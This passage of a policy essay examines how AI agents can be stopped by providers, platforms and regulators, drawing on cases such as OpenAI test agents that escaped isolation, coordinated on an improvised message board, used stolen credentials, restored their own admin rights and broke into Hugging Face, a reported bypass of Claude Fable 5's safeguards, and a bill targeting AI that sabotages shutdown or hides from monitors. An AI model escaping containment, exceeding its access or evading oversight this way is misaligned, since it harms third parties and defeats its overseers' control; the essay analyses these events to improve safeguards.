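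Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's user traffic at about 5%. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive tool and would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

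Developers would have been able to use their own OpenAI keys in Cursor, but only for some features. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists cloud agents, background agents and automations among the features those keys would not cover. The shut-off would therefore have stopped the agents that run with the least supervision, and their owners might not have noticed at once.

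The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, has OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind, and repeats unconfirmed speculation about both companies' commercial interests.

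OpenAI may have had good reason to distrust its new customer, but it probably would not have kept supplying its current models for another 76 days if it had expected serious misuse of them. Its worry about Astra is more believable as a safety concern because it withheld Astra from the start. The notice period also gave the two companies time to negotiate, and developers kept access to their models throughout.

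### Separate rules for emergencies and business decisions

These disputes suggest that a provider should have two powers with different limits.

In an emergency, either provider should be able to suspend an agent immediately, without the firm's consent. The provider should have specific evidence of harm, such as orders that follow instructions in a forged email, and should suspend only as many agents as needed to stop the harm. It should then tell the firm what it has suspended and why, and have someone available to review the decision. If the provider can't tell which customer's agent is causing the harm, it may have to suspend every customer's agents briefly, which is another reason to give each customer a separate key.

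A provider that wants to end a business relationship should have to give notice. The firm needs time to find another model and test it on its own orders, because an agent that worked well with one model may make different mistakes with another. A week is too short, but Cursor's 76 days would probably be enough for most firms. The provider could still withhold new models during the notice period, since no running agents depend on them yet.

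Providers would sometimes present a business decision as an emergency. Requiring them to record the evidence at the time would make this harder, though not impossible. A provider that cites an emergency and then leaves the customer's other agents running for two months would have to explain why.

### Who could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and went looking for answers to the test.

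OpenAI set the tasks, ran the agents and served the models, so it was the principal, the runtime provider and the model provider. No dispute with another company could have prevented it from stopping the agents. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no shutdown at this point |
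| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again and found other people's credentials | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
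| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It did not know who ran the agents |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI went on looking for running copies of the main model and its relatives | It shut down the known ones by 23 July and another on 29 July |

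OpenAI had an alarm and could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on duty did not think the activity was serious enough. It restarted its tests only two days after the credentials were revoked on 5 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that agents were passing messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

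Hugging Face recognised the attack and could block access to its own systems, but it could not stop agents on OpenAI's machines. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. With a way to trace an agent to its runtime provider, it could have contacted OpenAI on 11 July.

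Stopping a single agent would have achieved little. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents using the message board between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack. They ran in separate closed environments, so ending one process would have left hundreds of others with the same information. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

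Turning off one model would not have been enough either. An internal research model did most of the damage, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A provider also has to know everywhere a model runs in order to stop it. OpenAI shut down the workloads it knew about, then six days later found another copy from the research model's family still running.

OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent, task or workload. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also plans to define who may pause a test, isolate a system and approve its return to service.

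The rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alerts. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. Staff did receive an alarm on 27 June, but the test carried on unless someone decided to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false to let the test continue.

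A runtime provider that met both time limits would pause the purchasing agent within an hour of detecting a problem. An hour is reasonable for an investigation, but if an agent spends money, the provider should block new payments immediately and investigate afterwards.

### When an agent can use other people's credentials

The incident also suggests that revoking an agent's own credentials may not be enough to stop it. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems six days later.

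The agents used credentials that belonged to other people. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The agents also used someone's account at another company to store files. OpenAI had not issued any of these credentials and could not revoke them. The users or Hugging Face could have, but only if they had known the credentials were exposed. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them.

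Some access outlasted the agents that had obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to give themselves administrator rights again. Revoking a token doesn't help if someone can still make new ones, so OpenAI also had to replace what the agents could have used to make them.

When an agent may hold other people's credentials, then, the runtime provider has to do more than revoke the agent's own. It should:

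- stop every agent that could have received the credentials, and block their connections to the internet;
- search the agents' files and messages for credentials;
- report what it finds to each issuer, which can void them;
- replace any keys that someone could use to create new credentials.

The firm may face a small version of the same problem. Its purchasing agent reads a mailbox, and employees sometimes email each other passwords. If a forged email has misled the agent, the firm should assume that the agent or the email's sender has every password in that mailbox. Disconnecting the agent from Google stops it from finding more, but the firm still has to change the passwords the agent could have read.

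This evidence doesn't show how often ordinary agents use other people's credentials. OpenAI's models were attempting difficult security tasks, some of them probably impossible, with far more time than its customers' agents usually get. OpenAI reports that the standard instructions and software it gives customers greatly reduced such behaviour in early tests. But the models still found working credentials on the open internet, where any agent with web access might find them.

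### Stop controls operated by customers

Some security companies now sell tools that let customers stop AI agents themselves. CrowdStrike launched one, called AI Kill Switch, in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a customer's security team can use it to shut down an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the customer's network. The team doesn't have to wait for the agent's developer to agree that something is wrong.

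Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objects that a brake "doesn't tell you when to press it." He thinks the hard part is finding out in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells threat detection, so the argument suits its business, but the events of 27 June support him. OpenAI's staff knew which test was causing the alarm and could stop it, but they misjudged how serious the alarm was.

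Identifying the right agent is easier if the customer prepares. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list all their agents, give each an identity and divide them into small groups that they can control separately. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a security firm, recommended giving agents identities separate from those of the people who launch them. The purchasing agent lacks a separate identity at the marketplace, where it uses the firm's own login.

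Customer controls also reach only what the customer runs or connects to. CrowdStrike's control is part of a product that monitors agents inside an organisation. The firm's purchasing agent runs at the runtime provider, and its delivery sub-agent runs at a freight company, so blocking the office network would probably leave both running.

A customer should also check that a stop worked. *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, a Help Net Security article from a vendor of compliance software, proposes recording when the customer disabled an agent's identity and when anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, some part of the agent is still working. The firm would have to ask the marketplace when the delivery sub-agent last acted.

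This check would miss an agent that had switched to someone else's credentials, because its actions would appear under that person's name. After a suspected hijacking, the firm should also look for unusual activity in the accounts of employees whose passwords the agent could have read.

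## When a platform may refuse an agent

A platform can stop an agent on its service without help from the firm or the runtime provider. It can refuse any credential, whoever issued it, much as browser makers stopped accepting certificates from authorities they no longer trusted. It can also revoke credentials it issued itself.

The supplier marketplace, for example, can revoke the delivery sub-agent's token, but it can only refuse the payment token and the key that signs the purchasing agent's web requests. Refusal is easier to limit and undo than revocation. The marketplace could refuse the agent's new orders but let it track old ones, and it could lift the block in seconds, whereas after a revocation someone has to grant access again.

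### Refusing one agent instead of all of them

A program normally identifies itself to a website with a user-agent string, a short line of text in each request. Anyone can write any name there. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), a vendor's blog post, notes that a site can check the claim against a list of the operator's network addresses, but the operator has to keep that list current. A site that can't tell agents apart may block everything that looks automated, including agents its customers depend on.

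Web Bot Auth, the IETF's project for signed web requests, would let a site be more selective. Under the protocol that Meunier and Major (2026) set out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a line called Signature-Agent in each request gives the location of the operator's public keys. After checking the signature, the site can look up the operator in its own list of those it refuses.

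If the agent signed its requests, the marketplace could refuse them and keep serving employees who share the agent's login, because the employees' browsers wouldn't add the signature.

As with model keys, the runtime provider would need a separate signing key for each firm or each agent, so that a platform could refuse one key without turning away the provider's other customers.

A valid signature also provides limited evidence about a request. According to TinyFish's *Web Bot Auth Signs the Sender*, it must cover the destination, the signature's creation and expiry times, and the key's identity, but covering the particular page and the content of the request is optional. Prosopo argues that knowing who sent a request doesn't settle what the sender intends. If a forged email has misled the purchasing agent, its unwanted orders will still carry valid signatures.

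*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), another draft, proposes that operators publish a card stating who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect from it. Sites could then compare the agent's behaviour with the card. The operator writes the card, so it may be untrue, but an agent that sends ten times the stated number of requests gives the site a specific reason to refuse it.

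None of this works on an agent that doesn't sign its requests. The platform then has to guess from network addresses and behaviour which visitors are agents, and it may block some human customers by mistake. An operator that expects a refusal has a good reason to stay anonymous, so platforms that want agents to identify themselves will have to treat identified agents better than anonymous ones.

### The stolen Drift tokens, August 2025

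A 2025 theft shows why a platform may need to cut off many customers' agents at once. Salesloft, a sales software company, runs a chat agent called Drift that its customers put on their websites. Many of them had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their sales records. Thieves stole the OAuth tokens for those connections from Salesloft. Because the tokens were genuine, the thieves could read the records without exploiting a flaw in Salesforce, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports.

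Google's researchers found that the thieves took data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected. Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the connections together, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* (2025).

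The revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last date Google gives for the theft. It made the stolen tokens useless but probably prevented little of the damage. The thieves had also searched the records for passwords and for keys to customers' accounts at other companies, which neither Salesforce nor Salesloft could cancel.

Drift had a separate connection to Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for companies, and on 9 August the thieves used stolen tokens for that connection to get into a small number of mailboxes. Revoking the Salesforce tokens on 20 August did not affect the Workspace tokens. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that Google revoked the affected tokens and disabled the connection. By 29 August, Google was advising customers to treat any token for Drift's other connections as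 stolen, according to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025).

Every customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce lost a working connection, including those whose records the thieves hadn't touched. Customers that used Drift with Google Workspace lost that connection too, and Drift was removed from Salesforce's app store. In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to log in again and reconnect but, as Krebs on Security points out, didn't mention any stolen tokens. Customers therefore had no particular reason to look for missing data until Google published a warning on 26 August.

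Cutting off everyone was still the right decision. A platform can't tell a stolen copy of a token from the original, and hundreds of customers who didn't know about the theft could not have revoked their own tokens in time. A company may lose some sales enquiries when its chat agent stops working, but if its stolen token stays active, a thief could copy its whole customer list. Stolen tokens are an easy case, though, because the platform doesn't have to judge whether the agent itself behaved badly.

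### Amazon and the shopping agents

Amazon's disputes with AI companies are harder to judge, because keeping shopping agents out may also protect its business. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon tried technical blocks, formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued in November 2025. *US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google's Chrome browser.

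Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred the assistant from the store. She found that the assistant entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon."

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. The court based its reasoning on how Comet works, which the law firm WSGR explains in a note to clients. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, and only the browser contacts Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the store. The assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the law applies to people and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."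 The judges also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability.

McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the decision is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The court also did not order Amazon to let the assistant in. Amazon can still try to block it, but on these facts Amazon probably can't use the anti-hacking law to make Perplexity stop.

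The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet given a final ruling on whether Amazon can keep the assistant out.

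Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the terms they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage and Muse can't see them. Both statements could be true, since Meta's servers can store a password that the agent can't see, and a thief might still steal it from there.

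Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which gives some support to Perplexity's claim that Amazon is protecting its advertising. Agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", Perplexity said, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

### Does the user's permission settle the matter?

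Amazon's customers want their agents to enter the store, and Amazon doesn't. Courts and companies disagree about whether the customers' permission is enough.

The best argument for the customer is that she is already entitled to log in, compare products and place an order, and the agent only does what she could do by hand. Shops don't normally choose their customers' browsers or blind customers' screen readers. If platforms had to approve every tool, they could reject those that compare prices or skip advertisements and admit only their own. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, thought the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." Mozilla, which makes a browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

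Eric Goldman, whose blog carried McCarthy's analysis, worries that if websites could create legal barriers through their terms, people would have to find out whether they had permission before visiting each one, and could break the law by accident.

The best argument for the platform is that a customer can't give away access to someone else's computers. An Amazon customer can let an agent act for her, but her account is on Amazon's computers, and Amazon has to handle the returns and complaints if the agent orders the wrong things. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit compared this to a bank customer who lends a friend the key to her safe deposit box. The bank can still throw the friend out for arriving with a shotgun. Power Ventures had its users' permission but lost because it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

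Amazon compares AI agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. News publishers have an interest in the same principle, and their trade group, News/Media Alliance (2026), filed a brief supporting Amazon.

During the appeal over Comet, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. The court later found the case different from Power Ventures because Comet works through a browser on the user's own machine. WSGR therefore advises AI companies to avoid connecting their own servers directly to the sites their agents visit.

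The purchasing agent doesn't follow that advice. It runs on the runtime provider's servers and logs in to the marketplace from there, so the August ruling may not protect the provider. The marketplace would also have a better argument than Amazon had against Comet, because a runtime provider that stores thousands of customers' passwords attracts thieves, and a fault in its software could place wrong orders for many firms at once.

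Neither the customer's permission nor the platform's ownership of its servers settles every case. A customer's permission can't oblige Salesforce to honour a token that a thief has copied. If a platform rejects a safe agent because it ignores advertisements, owning the servers is a poor justification. The reason for a refusal therefore matters as much as who consented. A platform that cites security should be able to name the risk and should apply the same standard to its own agent.

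### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

In the EU, a regulator has ordered Meta to let other companies' AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. Companies use WhatsApp's business interface to exchange messages with customers through their own software, and AI companies had used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface. From 15 January 2026 only Meta's own assistant was available on WhatsApp, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026).

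The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta readmitted its rivals in March 2026 but charged them a fee. In April the Commission provisionally found that the fee had the same effect in practice as the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Meta said it would appeal, The Next Web's *The EU just ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back* reports.

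The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the three arguments the Commission rejected: that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues, and the Commission has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

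Meta had shut out a whole category of products from its service while keeping its own there. In the Drift case, the platforms cut off one product because thieves had its tokens. The Commission's order restores the earlier conditions of access. Those conditions presumably still let Meta block a single assistant in a similar emergency.

### Which EU rules protect an agent's access

Competition law limits what a dominant company may do, so it wouldn't help the purchasing agent if the firm could easily buy its parts elsewhere. The Commission's provisional view is that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* notes that temporary orders are rare because the Commission must show both a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. Even this urgent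 procedure did not end until almost five months after the ban took effect. A temporary order can reopen a market to AI companies, but it comes far too late for a firm whose agent a marketplace has wrongly blocked on a Friday evening.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives individual users more direct rights. Under Article 17, a service that stores users' information must give reasons when it suspends a user's account, or all or part of the service, because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the terms. It must state the facts, the legal or contractual ground, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and not to rely on automation alone to decide them. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

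These rights depend on why the platform acted. If the purchasing agent posted fake reviews and the marketplace closed the firm's account, the firm would be entitled to reasons and could complain. Article 17 probably wouldn't apply if the marketplace refused the agent for sending too many requests, because the problem would be the agent's conduct and not the information it had posted. Article 17 is even less likely to cover a refusal of the runtime provider's signing key, because the firm's account would stay open and the provider may not be a user of the marketplace.

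The EU's platform-to-business regulation (2019/1150) protects companies that sell to consumers through a platform. Article 4 requires the platform to give a seller its reasons by the time a suspension takes effect, and to give 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. The notice period doesn't apply in some cases, such as when the seller has repeatedly broken the terms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation and keep some provisions for a transitional period. The regulation applies until a repeal takes effect, so a seller should check its status before relying on it.

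This regulation doesn't help the firm with the purchasing agent, because the firm uses the marketplace to buy. It gives some protection to a shop whose agent manages its listings on a consumer marketplace. If the marketplace suspends the listings because of something the agent did, it owes the shop an explanation. It probably doesn't owe one if it revokes only the agent's token, since the shop can still sell.

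Competition law also treats a platform that once admitted agents more strictly than one that never did. According to Mondaq, a first refusal is generally unlawful only if rivals can't do without the access, but the threshold can be lower when a dominant company withdraws access it had granted. Meta opened its interface to other companies' assistants and then closed it, whereas Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow the assistant in. A dominant platform that expects to exclude agents later therefore has a legal reason never to issue them credentials.

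## What public authorities may order

The European Commission ordered Meta to let AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. Public authorities can also order companies to cut AI systems off, but these powers mostly cover whole products and models. An official who wanted to stop only one firm's AI purchasing agent would struggle to find a law that allows it.

### Four possible targets

An authority could direct an order at one credential (such as the agent's mailbox token), one deployed agent, a model, or a company that issues credentials. An order about the mailbox token would affect one firm, while an order about a model could stop every agent that calls it.

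Two texts deal directly with stopping AI systems. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is law, though some of its duties don't apply yet. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. The US Commerce Department has also used export controls against two models.

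| Target | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | No power in the AI Act | H.R. 9917 comes closest, with the suspension of one account at a model provider |
| One deployed agent | National authorities can restrict the product, but for all its customers | The same account suspension |
| A model | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Export controls; H.R. 9917 would add orders from slowing a model to shutting it down |
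| An issuer of credentials | eIDAS supervisors can act against trust service providers | No power in H.R. 9917 |

Neither the AI Act nor H.R. 9917 gives an authority power over an individual agent's credential. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or DHS consider a risk. Because this clause only requires companies to have the capability, DHS could order a suspension only after a serious incident. Like a revoked model key, a suspended account would leave the agent's mailbox and payment tokens working, and it would also stop other firms' agents if they shared the account.

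A court could presumably order an issuer to revoke a single credential. One court has issued an order about particular certificates, barring DigiCert from revoking those of one customer. Before a court could order a revocation, someone would have to bring a case and identify the issuer.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. For the purchasing agent, the provider would usually be the runtime provider and the deployer would be the firm. Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that sorted the firm's job applications would be.

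| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that a person can stop it | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act | Same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Suspend use of a dangerous system and report it | Same dates |
| 79 | National market surveillance authority | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
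| 93 | European Commission | Request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. Articles 79 and 93 still apply from the Act's general starting date.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system, but a button that meets this requirement could still leave the agent's tokens valid. In the report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compare the requirement with guidance from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, which calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. The article and the guidance both concern how companies build AI systems,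 not which official may stop one. A Singapore government case study adds that the switch should run separately from the agent so that the agent can't tamper with it.

Articles 20 and 26 require companies to act first. A provider that has reason to think its system violates the Act must take action immediately, without waiting for an order. A deployer must suspend a system if using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

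Under Article 79, a national authority that suspects such a danger investigates the system. If the system breaks the Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict the system on its national market. A recall can disable agents already in use, while a withdrawal only stops further supply.

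This procedure would do little about the purchasing agent's unwanted orders, because wasted money isn't normally a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fifteen working days is also far too long for an agent that places an order every ten minutes. Until the high-risk duties apply, authorities can mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind behind most agents, to reduce risks if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a danger to the EU as a whole. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first discuss the matter with the provider and make any commitments it offers binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process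 suits a model with a lasting fault better than a recently hijacked agent.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without a law written for that purpose. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

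The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder an attacker who could use another model.

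Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis for the Commerce Department's "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

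Whether either provision applies depends on what counts as an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable 5's users send it questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting enough answers to train another model. According to the essay, however, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

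Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

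Agents that depended on Fable 5 lost access to it, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies about interruptions and advised them to look for internal tools and customer systems that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It singled out software that automatically adopts the latest model. An agent with that setting could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working on the 12th, even if no one at the firm had chosen the model. Anthropic's accounts don't give the number of agents affected.

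The order did not directly affect the agents' other credentials. A runtime provider could reasonably have switched the purchasing agent to another model, because nobody had accused the agent of anything. After Fable 5 returned, requests that the new filter blocked went to Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent could still change models partway through a job.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the thresholds could change before anyone applied them.

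Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. DHS could order any of these after a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside testing:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
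- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing its rules, DHS would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent services to an older version. Anadolu Agency points out that the company, not the government, would carry out the order.

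The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. After an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. Breaking the bill's general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

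The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to the company's customers, and it doesn't limit how long an order can last.

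In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that, someone would have to introduce it again.

### Whether the bill covers the incidents that prompted it

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the problems with Fable 5. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu Agency both noted that the bill might not cover the break-in. The bill's text supports their doubt, though not conclusively.

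The main obstacle is the exception for "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. Once the agents had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, their environment was no longer controlled and the systems they were attacking were real, so DHS could argue that the exception had stopped applying. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

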